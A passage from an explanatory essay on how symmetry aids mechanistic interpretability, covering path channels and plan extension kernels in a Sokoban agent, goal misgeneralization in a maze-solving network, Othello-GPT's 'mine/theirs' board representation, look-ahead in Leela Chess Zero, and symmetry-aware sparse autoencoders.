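Bush and colleagues' smallest probes map the 32 activations at a square to five possible outputs (the four directions and "never"), so they need only 32 × 5 = 160 weights, which are the same at every square. The team measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both false alarms and misses. In the second layer, the probes for the direction of the next box push scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for all four directions. The same kind of probe on the raw board scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the probe's input raised the second-layer scores only slightly, so the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

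The network's plan seems to be more like a map, with an arrow on each square that a box or the agent will use, than a list of moves. Bush and colleagues trained larger probes, with 10,240 weights, to read the whole board and predict the agent's action one to ten moves ahead. These did only a little better than probes that read the raw picture.

The map also takes time to fill in. In one set of levels, pushing the nearest box straight onto its target blocks a corridor that leads to another box. The agent solved at least half of these levels without thinking steps when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three thinking steps to do so when it was fourteen squares long. The arrows spread back from the far end of the corridor, and the agent's plan for the nearest box changed when they reached the entrance.

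To test whether the agent uses the map, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" weights to the activations along the short route, and its weights for the correct direction at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Layer | Agent takes the long route | Agent pushes the box along the long route |
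|---|---|---|
| first | 94.6% | 56.2% |
| second | 90.1% | 72.7% |
| third | 98.8% | 80.6% |

Random vectors of similar size succeeded in 28% to 34% of the agent levels and 4% to 32% of the box levels. So disturbing the network can cause some detours by itself, but not most of them. The published rates average over the rotated and reflected versions of each level, so we can't tell from them whether steering works equally well in every direction.

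Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar intervention less reliable on ordinary moves in hard levels. Changing the planned direction of a box worked 49.3% of the time on average. The success rate was 82.5% when they tried every alternative direction and counted a success if at least one worked, excluding those that immediately trapped the box. Changing the agent's own planned direction worked 7.1% of the time on average and 20.7% by the second measure.

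### Path channels

Four of the same researchers then went through the released network's 96 channels by hand. They found that many of them can be read directly, without a probe. A strong value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* sorts the channels like this:

| Group | Channels | What they represent |
|---|---|---|
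| box movement | 20 | where boxes will move in one particular direction |
| agent movement | 10 | where the agent will move in one particular direction |
| combined paths | 29 | movements in two or more directions |
| next action, local | 4 | the agent's next move, marked at its own square |
| next action, everywhere | 4 | the same move, marked across the whole board |
| objects | 8 | mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
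| no label | 21 | unclear |

The 59 channels in the first three rows are the path channels. To test whether they hold the plan, the researchers erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute those channels from the current board. This removes stored plans but leaves the channels working. On medium-difficulty levels, the solve rate fell by 57.6% when they did this to the path channels and by 10.5% when they did it to the other 37. Doing it to a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels explains only part of the difference.

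They also edited channels to change the agent's next action. The table compares these edits with the earlier probes.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| next-action channels, everywhere | 99.7% |
| next-action channels, local | 98.9% |
| box and agent channels together | 88.1% |
| box channels | 86.3% |
| agent channels | 53.2% |
| box probe | 82.5% |
| agent probe | 20.7% |

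The agent channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and their score is lower because the test also included moves when it was pushing one. For boxes, the channels' advantage over the probe is within the margin of error. The more important gain is that channels have weights, so an analyst can look up the kernel that connects the "box right" channel to the "box down" channel and see what the network does with the plan.

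Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves ten to fifty steps away. The network needs both when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, for example when one will go right from it and another will later go down. The short-term "right" channel blocks the short-term "down" channel at that square, while a long-term channel holds the later move. Once the first box has passed, the blocking stops and the later move transfers to the short-term "down" channel.

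### How a plan grows and shrinks

The network starts its plan at the boxes and targets. The encoder, which processes the picture before the ConvLSTM layers, has no nonlinearity, so the researchers could multiply its kernels together into a single nine-by-nine kernel from the picture to each gate. For most of the box channels they examined, these kernels mark a few squares ahead of each box, in the channel's direction, and a few squares leading up to each target. A "box right" channel therefore begins with marks to the right of each box and to the left of each target.

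Further kernels, called plan extension kernels, lengthen these fragments. Suppose "box right" is active at some square:

- The forward kernel activates "box right" one square further right, where the box would land.
- The backward kernel activates it one square to the left, where the box would have come from.
- A turn kernel activates "box down" or "box up" at the landing square, so that the route can change direction there.

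These kernels encode how a push changes a box's position, so together they form part of a model of the game. The turn kernels have smaller weights than the straight ones, so a route tends to continue straight until something stops it. Fragments grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time. On one 20×20 level, they grew seven to ten squares from each end within four steps.

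Walls, targets and boxes stop the growth. The encoder and the object channels add negative numbers to the path channels at these places, cancelling the activation that would otherwise spread further.

The same negative numbers let the network abandon a dead end. In the 20×20 level, a fragment growing backwards from the target went straight through a junction, hit a wall, turned and hit another wall. The second wall produced a strong negative value in a "box right" channel. Because the fragment had grown backwards, the forward kernel carried this value back along it to the junction. There it weakened the activation, so the other branch took over and the two ends of the route met.

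The researchers checked this by making the negative values at the wall positive, and the network then planned a route through the wall. They repeated the test on 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan was about to collapse next to a negative value. Flipping the sign saved that part of the plan in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The lower figure is partly expected, because negative values in short-term channels also help choose between directions.

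### One box with two equal routes

In a simplified version of one of the researchers' examples, a box stands at the top left of a three-by-three area and its target is at the bottom right. The centre is a wall, and open floor surrounds the area. The box can reach the target by going down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice.

The plan for the first route is "down" at the top left and middle left, then "right" at the bottom left and bottom middle. The plan for the second route is "right" at the top left and top middle, then "down" at the top right and middle right. The two plans conflict only at the top left, where the box is now.

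In the researchers' example, both routes were already partly visible during the network's first step, and "down" and "right" had similar values at the box's square. The extension kernels lengthened both routes from both ends while the short-term channels at the box's square inhibited each other, which the researchers call a winner-takes-all mechanism. "Down" had won by the end of the second step, and the extension kernels then strengthened the rest of its route. When the researchers removed the kernels between "box down" and "box right" in a similar level, both routes stayed active.

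"Down" won because its channels reinforced themselves slightly more strongly than the "right" channels did. A made-up example shows why a slight difference is enough. Both channels start at 1. Each update multiplies "down" by 1.6 and "right" by 1.5, then subtracts half of the other channel's previous value from each.

| Update | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| start | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
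| 2 | 1.26 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.54 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 3.10 | −0.40 |

In the real network, the squashing functions would limit the growth. If both multipliers were 1.5, both values would stay at 1 forever. An exactly equivariant network would get stuck in the same kind of tie if the agent stood on the diagonal through the box and the target. The real network's lack of symmetry is useful here because it can break the tie.

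The network must then turn the chosen route into a move. To push the box down, the agent must stand above it, so a kernel copies "box down" into "agent down" one square higher. The agent channels have their own extension kernels, which find a path from the agent to that square. The local next-action channels pick out the move at the agent's current position. Pooling spreads this information across the board, and the final dense layer reads it.

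Analysis of the network's weights shows that its path channels hold rival routes, and that their strength acts as a value when the routes compete. Before this analysis, Taufeeque and colleagues had tentatively concluded in 2024 that the network does not search, because they found no competing plans active at the same time and no value attached to each plan.

The network usually chooses short routes because they connect sooner. This value doesn't measure length, even though the agent loses 0.1 points of reward with every move. To separate length from connection time, the researchers planted two unfinished routes in the network's activations, one 13 squares long and one 7. The network chose the longer route when both were missing two squares, but chose the shorter one when the longer was missing three squares and the shorter two.

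### Other training runs and larger boards

The researchers looked for the same structure in four more networks, trained from different random weights. They labelled the channels automatically, by how well each one predicted future moves. Each of the five networks had 21 to 31 box channels and 6 to 8 agent channels. All had forward and backward extension kernels, and most had clear winner-takes-all weights. In the main network, the winner-takes-all pattern appeared after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps.

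The automatic labels are rough. Automatic labeling classifies 31 channels in the main network as box channels, whereas the researchers had counted 20 by hand. The replication is good evidence that the general mechanism recurs, but weaker evidence about the exact number of channels.

Taufeeque and colleagues also tested the network on larger boards. Its final dense layer only accepts a 10×10 grid, so they replaced that layer with a small readout of 135 parameters. The network could then solve some levels three to four times larger in area than those it had trained on, but it failed on long zigzag corridors when the board was larger than 15×15.

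The path channels showed that this happens because the plan fades as it gets longer. If a signal kept 90% of its strength at each square, for example, it would have 35% left after 10 squares and 4% after 30. The researchers multiplied the kernels that update the layers' activations by 1.2. The network then solved zigzag levels up to 25×25 and a 40×40 version of the level with the dead ends. For the 40×40 level, the main text of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* gives a factor of 1.4, while its appendix gives 1.2 and shows a plan getting stuck in a loop at 1.4. Whichever factor is correct, the explanation led to a change in the weights that improved the agent's behaviour, which is a stricter test than decoding a plan with a probe.

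### What translation symmetry contributed

Because the network is convolutional, the researchers had to label 96 channels instead of 9,600 separate neurons (96 for each of the 100 squares). Labeling 96 channels by hand is tedious but possible.

Convolution also encourages the network to represent the plan for each square at the matching position in its channels, so a researcher can overlay a channel on the level and see a route. Extension kernels are easy to recognize because one square to the right in the kernel means one square to the right on the board. The probes also depended on this spatial correspondence. Bush and colleagues describe spatial localization as an assumption of their method, and they expect it to fail for agents without convolutional layers, such as those that control simulated robots through fully connected networks.

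The network was also convenient in a way that has less to do with symmetry. Taufeeque and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which split activations into simpler features, on the main network. Every interpretable feature they found was already present in a single channel, at least as cleanly. Convolution doesn't guarantee this, because a convolutional network can spread a feature over many channels.

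Translation symmetry is not exact in these agents, for three reasons:

- **Borders.** The convolutions pad the edge of the grid, and the main network also receives an extra channel that marks the boundary. Some channels make use of absolute position. The researchers' notes describe one in which a single square near the edge seems to track time or expected reward, and another that lights up in the upper right corner.
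- **Pooling.** Each layer also receives averages and maxima taken over the whole board. The main network feeds these back in the same way at every square, so they carry information across long distances without revealing where it came from. In Bush and colleagues' agent, every square has its own weights for the pooled values, about 131,000 in each layer, so the same summary can have a different effect at each square.
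- **The final dense layer.** It has separate weights for every square. In the main network it holds about 0.8 million of the 1.29 million parameters, so nearly two thirds of the network has no translation symmetry at all.

The next-action channels compute the move and copy it across the squares of the board before it reaches the dense layer. This keeps the dense layer from making the network very hard to explain.

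### Are the four directions alike?

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* does not measure rotational equivariance, but its tables allow a rough comparison of the four directions. This comparison is a reading of the published data, not a result the researchers claim. The last three rows come from the other network and show the scores of Bush and colleagues' single-square probes for box pushes.

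| | Up | Down | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| box channels | 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| of these, in the first, second and third layers | 2, 0, 1 | 3, 3, 0 | 2, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 2 |
| of these, long-term | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| agent channels | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| next-action channels | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| probe score, first layer | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| probe score, second layer | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
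| probe score, third layer | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

If a quarter turn only swapped channels, every "up" channel would need its own "right" channel in the same layer, and so on around the four directions. The next-action channels could meet this condition, but the box channels don't, and neither do the agent channels, because ten channels can't be divided equally among four directions. A half turn doesn't only swap channels either, since the second layer has three "box down" channels and no "box up" channel.

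The counts depend on judgement, though. The researchers' notes describe two of the "combined" channels only as responding to leftward box moves, and reclassifying them as "left" would raise that group's count from five to seven. The match might also be between combinations of channels, which counting individual channels would miss.

The probes read combinations, and their scores suggest a closer match. In the second layer, all four directions are about equally easy to read. The scores differ more in the other layers, but no direction is always the worst. "Up" has the lowest score in the first layer and the highest in the third. The scores show that the information about the four directions is similar in quality, but not that the same mechanism produces it.

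The extension kernels are better evidence of shared structure. When the researchers averaged the kernels for each direction, all four averages showed the same basic pattern, with large weights pointing along the direction of travel. Many individual kernels match the ideal pattern, but most are shifted or have an extra square or two. A template would therefore describe the average kernel well but many individual kernels only approximately.

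A proper comparison of the kernels would have to correct for two other irregularities. One is that some channels mark a planned move with positive numbers and others with negative ones. In the second layer, for instance, an important "box down" channel is negative and its "box right" counterpart is positive.

The other is position. In 71 of the 96 channels, the pattern is displaced from the squares it describes, usually by one square. All but one of these displacements are upwards, to the left or both. If the channels were exact rotated copies, a channel displaced upwards would have a partner displaced to the right, but no channel is displaced that way. A likely cause is the encoder, whose two kernels are four squares wide and so have no central square. The displacement would then be a side effect of the architecture that did not need correcting during training. It is harmless once the analyst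 knows about it, but a search for rotated copies that did not correct for it would fail.

The directions also differ in strength. "Down" reinforces itself more than "right" does in the winner-takes-all weights. The readout that Taufeeque and colleagues used for larger boards also suggests that the four signals are on different scales. They fitted it to imitate the dense layer, using the same weights to combine the signals in all four directions and a separate constant for each direction. The constant was 0.33 for "up" and between −0.09 and −0.05 for the others. This doesn't mean that the agent prefers going up, because the constant may compensate for a weaker "up" signal.

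Comparing the five training runs could show whether these differences come from the starting weights, but the published channel counts for the other four networks don't separate the directions.

A direct test would also take fairly little work, because the main network's weights are public. Someone could correct the signs and positions, rotate the averaged "up" kernels by 90 degrees and measure how much they differ from the "right" kernels. By the earlier count, exact D4 symmetry would mean that four direction channels need only 21 free weights per layer instead of 144. The test would show how much of the real kernels those 21 weights capture.

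So far, rotation has shortened the explanation more than the work of finding it. The account of how "box right" grows also describes the other three directions once the direction words are changed. But the researchers inspected every channel in every direction to produce that account. An analyst who studied only "right" and generalized from it would have been wrong about the number of channels, their signs and the outcome of ties.

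### What remains unexplained

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* presents its account as partial, and 21 channels, more than a fifth of the total, have no label. The researchers describe them as not very useful. Erasing the memory of all the non-path channels causes a modest loss, which is consistent with that description, but the test doesn't isolate the 21 or remove what they compute within a single step.

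Some of the agent's behaviour has no explanation either. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, which can save steps. The known mechanism explains how each box gets a route, but not what determines when the agent switches between boxes. A small change, such as moving the agent by one square or altering the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason. In one level, the agent keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target.

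It is also unclear how far the mechanism extends beyond DRC. Bush and colleagues found similar plans in a convolutional network without recurrence, but those plans improved from layer to layer instead of from tick to tick. Nobody has traced that network's kernels in the same detail. In a simplified Pac-Man game, where ghosts chase the agent, they found little with their original probe for the agent's movements. A probe limited to the next 16 steps could predict which squares the agent would visit, but the agent's directions were harder to decode from a single square.

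## What happens when the world is only partly symmetric?

Sokoban's rules are the same under all eight rotations and reflections of the board. In many other worlds with a board or map, either a rule depends on direction, or the rules are symmetric but the agent trained only on lopsided examples. Researchers have closely studied three networks in such worlds: one that navigates mazes, one that predicts legal moves in Othello, and one that plays chess.

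### A maze with the cheese always in one corner

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained convolutional networks to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. Each network's input is an image of the whole maze, so the state includes the cheese's position, and the rules and rewards have full D4 symmetry.

The training mazes did not have the full D4 symmetry. The cheese was always in or near the top right corner, and the mouse always started at the bottom left. The only members of D4 that leave both corners in place are the identity and the reflection across the diagonal joining them, which swaps up and right.

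When the cheese was always exactly in the top right corner during training, the agent later ignored cheese placed elsewhere and ran to that corner. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of these networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. It had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right five-by-five squares. In new mazes it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4% of the mazes where the two routes diverge. A statistical model raised this to 82.4% using three distances: from the cheese to the corner, and from the cheese to the point where the routes diverge, measured both in steps and in a straight line. Leaving out the distance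 to the corner lowered the accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point. The most useful of the three predictors was therefore the distance to a fixed place on the map.

The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16×16 grid. Mini and colleagues looked through them and found eleven that were most active where the cheese was. They replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. If the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, the most likely move where the routes split changed in 40% of cases. If it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%, so the channels carry some other information too.

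Next, they set one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to a large positive value. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves leading straight to it. In 13×13 mazes, the average was 0.647 per move when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. At 0.695 per move, the mouse would complete a ten-move path without deviating only about 3% of the time.

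Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too. The edits also worked less well for squares far from the route between the start and the top right corner, so an analyst who tested only squares near that route would have overestimated how well they work.

As with the Sokoban network, translation symmetry made the analysis much easier, leaving 128 channels to inspect instead of 32,768 neurons. D4 symmetry helped much less, because the behaviour the researchers most wanted to explain broke that symmetry. The diagonal reflection still provides a test, since squares that mirror each other across that diagonal should, on average, be equally easy to target.

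### What an equivariant agent could not have learned

A network with D4 symmetry built in could not have learned to prefer the top right corner as such. Its policy would satisfy

π(ga|gs) = π(a|s)

for every transformation g. The probability of a whole path is a product of such terms, so rotating the maze rotates the agent's paths with it. If P(c|s) is the probability that the agent ends in corner c when it starts from state s, then P(gc|gs) = P(c|s).

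Now take one maze and average over its eight rotated and reflected versions. Each corner of the original maze lands at the top right in exactly two of them, so

(1/8) Σ_g P(top right|gs) = (1/4) Σ_c P(c|s) ≤ 1/4.

Whatever its training data, the agent therefore ends equally often in each corner, and so at most a quarter of the time at the top right. If it runs to the top right in one maze, it has to run to the bottom left when that maze is rotated by 180 degrees.

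But the agent could learn a symmetric rule that leads to the same place. The mouse always started at the bottom left, so an agent with memory could learn to seek the corner opposite its starting point, which was the top right in every training maze.

A wrong goal that has nothing to do with direction is also compatible with equivariance. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Rotating the maze moves the gem and the path to it together, so "go to the yellow object" satisfies the equation. In a third game, an agent needed keys to open chests and earned rewards only for the chests. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When keys outnumbered chests instead, the agent usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining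 chests, which is also a symmetric mistake.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses mazes with goals in three colours and four shapes. Three of the shapes, crosses, plusses and rings, look the same after any transformation in D4, so equivariance would not limit which of them an agent prefers.

Changing the training data can correct both kinds of mistake. In CoinRun, a platform game where the coin was usually at the right-hand end of the level, placing it at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. The maze agent was harder to correct, and relied on location until the cheese's training region was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds the maze task with an adjustable share of randomly placed cheese. It also moves the usual corner to the top left, which would only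 rotate or reflect the wrong goal.

Imposing D4 would also prevent an agent from ever learning to go to the top right if the reward really were there and nothing visible marked it. The partially equivariant architectures of Chang and colleagues are one way to avoid this problem.

Even with an ordinary network, an analyst can use the equation to test for directional goals by rotating the maze and checking whether the path rotates too. This takes little effort and doesn't require knowing in advance which direction the agent prefers. But rotating the maze also puts this mouse in an unfamiliar starting corner, which could disrupt its behaviour for reasons other than a directional goal.

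### From black and white to mine and theirs

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move flips any of the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line. The rules have sixteen symmetries, made up of the eight rotations and reflections of the board (the group D4), each with or without swapping the colours and whose turn it is.

Othello's starting position breaks some of the board's symmetries. It has two white discs on one diagonal of the central four squares and two black discs on the other, and Black moves first. A quarter turn would exchange the two colours, so a legal sequence of moves can become illegal when rotated. Apart from leaving the board unchanged, only the half turn and the two diagonal reflections keep every legal sequence legal.

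Li and colleagues trained a small language model on these lists in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). The model, Othello-GPT, had to predict legal next moves without being given the board. A nonlinear probe could still read the colour of each disc from the model's activations, but linear probes did poorly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tried different labels. Instead of black and white, they asked whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). These are the accuracies at each probe's best layer:

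| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| linear | mine, theirs, empty | 99.6% |

A little algebra explains the gap. Let p be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is, and let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs". A disc is black when m × p = 1 and white when m × p = −1. A linear probe can't multiply m by p. It can only compute a score such as

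w₁m + w₂p + b.

A disc is black when (m, p) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and white when it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). For each colour, the two scores add up to 2b, so the probe can't give positive scores to both black cases and negative scores to both white ones. It can still recognize empty squares, which make up about half the board on average over a game. A probe that recognized them all and guessed the colour of every disc would score roughly 75%, close to the actual result.

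The labels "mine" and "theirs" remove the symmetry between the players, because exchanging the colours and the turn leaves the labels and the legal moves unchanged. The network can therefore use the same machinery for both players. Nanda and colleagues found some attention heads that attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others that attend only to the opponent's. Each head switches between odd and even moves as the turn changes.

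Interventions confirmed that the network uses this representation. The researchers added the probe's direction for "mine" or "theirs" to the activations to change the owner of a disc, then compared the predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. However, the board representation may not be the whole mechanism, because in the second half of the game the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board.

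Symmetry is more useful here for suggesting what to look for than for reducing the number of parts. The researchers noted only in hindsight that the game's symmetry makes "mine" and "theirs" sensible labels. Someone who began by listing the game's symmetries could have tried these labels from the start.

The geometry of the board gave no comparable help. Othello-GPT receives each move as an arbitrary symbol, and nothing in its architecture connects a square with its neighbours or its mirror image. The linear probes therefore have separate weights for each of the 64 squares, 98,304 in total, whereas Bush and colleagues' smallest Sokoban probes needed 160. The result is not specific to one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found that seven different language models learned the board layout with up to 99% accuracy and that their board features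 were very similar.

### What pawns and castling remove

A chessboard has the same shape as an Othello board, but pawns only move forward, White's up the board and Black's down. A quarter turn of the board would make them move sideways, and a half turn would make them move backwards.

A left-right reflection preserves the direction in which pawns move but interferes with castling, a special move of the king and a rook from their starting squares. From White's side, the king starts just right of the centre line, and the reflection puts it just left, where the rules don't allow castling. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which tests language models on mirrored positions, therefore has to remove castling rights that the mirrored position can't have. This affected 349 of its 500 pairs of positions.

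One symmetry always remains in chess. Flipping the board top to bottom and swapping the colours, the castling rights and the turn gives an equivalent position, because Black's pawns become White's and now move up the board.

| Position | Transformations that preserve the rules | Number |
|---|---|---|
| any | rotation by 0 degrees; flip with colour swap | 2 |
| neither side can castle | these two, each with or without a left-right reflection | 4 |
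| neither side can castle, and no pawns | all of D4, each with or without a colour swap | 16 |

Lost castling rights and captured pawns never come back, so a chess game can only become more symmetric as it goes on.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, builds the colour swap into its input. Its network always receives the board from the side of the player to move, with the pieces marked as the player's or the opponent's. This is the standard-orientation method from earlier, applied to a two-element group. The symmetry isn't quite exact, because one part of the input still indicates whether Black is to move (*UniMaia*, 2026).

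*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) shows how much the built-in symmetry matters by comparing Leela's evaluations of equivalent positions on a scale from −1 to 1. Swapping the colours in 400,000 positions from master games changed the evaluation by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of cases. The paper also tests rotations and reflections on 200,000 artificial positions with no pawns or castling rights. The largest change across seven transformations exceeded 0.05 in 20.2% of these positions. A single transformation therefore caused such a change at least 2.9% of the time on average (20.2% divided by seven), about seven times as often as the colour swap did. Part of this gap may come from the artificial positions, which are unlike those in ordinary games.

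### Looking ahead in Leela

Leela normally combines its network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the network considers future moves by itself, with the search switched off. The network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version of it didn't. They counted each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the second turn of the player who moves first.

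They found three kinds of evidence:

- **Important squares.** The researchers replaced the activations at one square with those from a slightly altered board. Doing this in layer 10, at the square where the third move would land, lowered the odds of the correct first move by enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. The most sensitive of the unrelated squares had a much smaller effect, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.
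- **A link back from the future move.** One attention head often carries information from the square where the third move lands to the square where the first move lands. Setting this single connection to zero had a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together.
- **A readable plan.** A simple probe could predict where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

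This is good evidence that the network looks ahead in difficult positions, but it doesn't provide an algorithm like the one for the Sokoban network's path channels. Jenner and colleagues also didn't test whether the network compares several lines of play.

The colour swap simplified the work, since one analysis covers both White and Black. A more local symmetry also helped. Every member of D4 preserves the pattern of a knight's eight possible moves and the patterns for rooks and bishops, even though pawns and castling break the symmetry of the game as a whole. Jenner and colleagues found 22 attention heads that connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. So we can describe a knight head with one rule instead of listing all 336 knight moves on the board. But the researchers identified these heads by eye, so we don't know how evenly each one treats the eight directions.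 The network also receives information about which squares a single move can connect, so it didn't have to learn this geometry from scratch.

Leela's attention has an extra term that depends on the whole position, and Jenner and colleagues expected it to make the attention patterns harder to explain. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar term in a network that predicts human moves. For any given square, the extra term was fairly similar across positions (average correlation 0.77), but it was almost unrelated between squares in the same position. Ordinary attention showed the opposite pattern. The extra term therefore seems to carry mostly geometric information, which an analyst could study separately from the content of a position. Monroe and colleagues call their interpretability results preliminary and note that researchers would first have to identify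 the right symmetries in other domains.

### Different puzzles, different mechanisms

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) groups chess puzzles by the pattern of squares on which successive moves land. The label 112 means that the first two moves land on the same square and the third on a different one, while 123 means that all three squares differ. The labels ignore where the squares are, so they treat any two squares as interchangeable. Chess does not have this symmetry, but the grouping still revealed differences that an average over all puzzles had hidden.

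The attention head that Jenner and colleagues singled out was the most important for puzzles of type 112 but mattered less for the other types. Two different heads stood out for type 111, and no head had a strong effect for types 122 or 123. In 83% of their puzzles, the first two moves land on the same square, so their average results mainly describe such cases. A template taken from type 112 would be a poor guide to the other types.

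Cruz did find signs of repetition over time. The network seems to handle the player's third, fifth and seventh moves in similar ways, although the evidence for the seventh is weak. If this is right, an explanation of one future move could serve as a template for later ones, even if the board has no symmetry. Cruz also found evidence that the network considers alternative lines, because disrupting the squares involved in one line often made it choose the other.

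The network may not play the move it finds by looking ahead. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the activations at each layer into a choice of move. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the correct move but the final layer gave another, usually a quieter one. The look-ahead mechanism still worked in these "forgotten" puzzles, and probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

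Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the solution. When they changed the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles in a separate test set. This is strong evidence that the preference contributes to the failures, though they don't know how the network implements it. In a broader set of puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 more but fail 129 it had previously solved.

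An analyst who had traced only the look-ahead mechanism would have predicted the wrong move in these puzzles.

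## Can symmetry be used to find features automatically?

Researchers found the feature families in InceptionV1 and the path channels in the Sokoban network by inspecting neurons and channels one at a time. This takes too long for larger networks, and it fails when a network spreads a feature over many neurons. The usual automatic method is the sparse autoencoder. Two versions take symmetry into account, although the published tests use only images and synthetic data.

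### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features. Its encoder turns the activations ψ(x) into a code, which is a list of strengths z₁, z₂ and so on. Its decoder then rebuilds the activations as

ψ(x) ≈ Σ_i z_i(x) D_i,

where D_i is the direction in activation space that stands for feature i. There are usually several times more features than neurons, but training keeps almost all the strengths at zero for any one input.

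Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations (3, 4), and the autoencoder has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The codes (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5) both rebuild the activations exactly. Training favours the second because it uses one feature instead of two. An analyst then tries to name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. Features can be hard to name because they may collapse, duplicate or absorb one another when the training settings are poor, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns.

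Symmetric data cause a further problem because, unless a network is invariant to rotation, the same object in four orientations produces four different activations. The autoencoder has no information that these activations represent the same object, so it needs four directions for one concept, or up to eight under D4. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Erdogan and Lucic, 2025, later revised) describes two possible failures. An autoencoder with too few features learns directions that don't line up with the real ones. A wider one has room for every orientation, but its directions overlap and interfere with each other.

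In the last layer of the Sokoban network, for example, Taufeeque and colleagues' sparse autoencoder learned the agent's next move as four separate features, one for each direction. The features' F1 scores ranged from 76.2% for "left" to 87.6% for "down", and averaged 5.9 percentage points below those of single channels. The autoencoder doesn't link the four features. That hardly matters when an analyst already knows to look for four directions, but it would matter with hundreds of unnamed features.

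### Group crosscoders

The first method to build symmetry into the search came from Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*. Crosscoders are sparse autoencoders that look for the same feature in different layers or different models. A group crosscoder looks for the same feature in different orientations instead. Gorton used a group of 32 transformations, made up of sixteen rotations, each with or without a reflection, and applied it to the last of InceptionV1's early layers. The procedure has four steps:

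1. Choose ten points in each image, favouring places with large activations and avoiding the edges.
2. Run the network on all 32 versions of the image, and find where each point has moved to in each version.
3. Join the activations at the 32 matching points into one long list with 32 blocks.
4. Train an encoder that receives only the block from the original image, and a decoder that has to predict all 32 blocks from the resulting code.

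Each feature's direction therefore also has 32 blocks. They describe how the network responds to the feature in every orientation.

To see how this reveals copies, take only the four quarter turns and a layer with four neurons, which detect curves facing up, right, down and left. As the image turns clockwise, a curve that started facing up activates the neurons in the order up, right, down, left, which gives its four blocks. A curve that started facing right has the blocks right, down, left, up. No neuron is active in the same block of both lists, so their cosine similarity is 0. Shifting the second list one block later, with the last block moving to the front, makes it identical to the first and raises the similarity to 1.

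Gorton's test tries every such shift and keeps the best match:

S_ij = max_g cos(f_i, g f_j),

where f_i and f_j are the directions of the two features. For a reflection, the test swaps the rotated and reflected halves of the list and reverses the order of the rotations in the second half, because a clockwise turn looks anticlockwise in a mirror.

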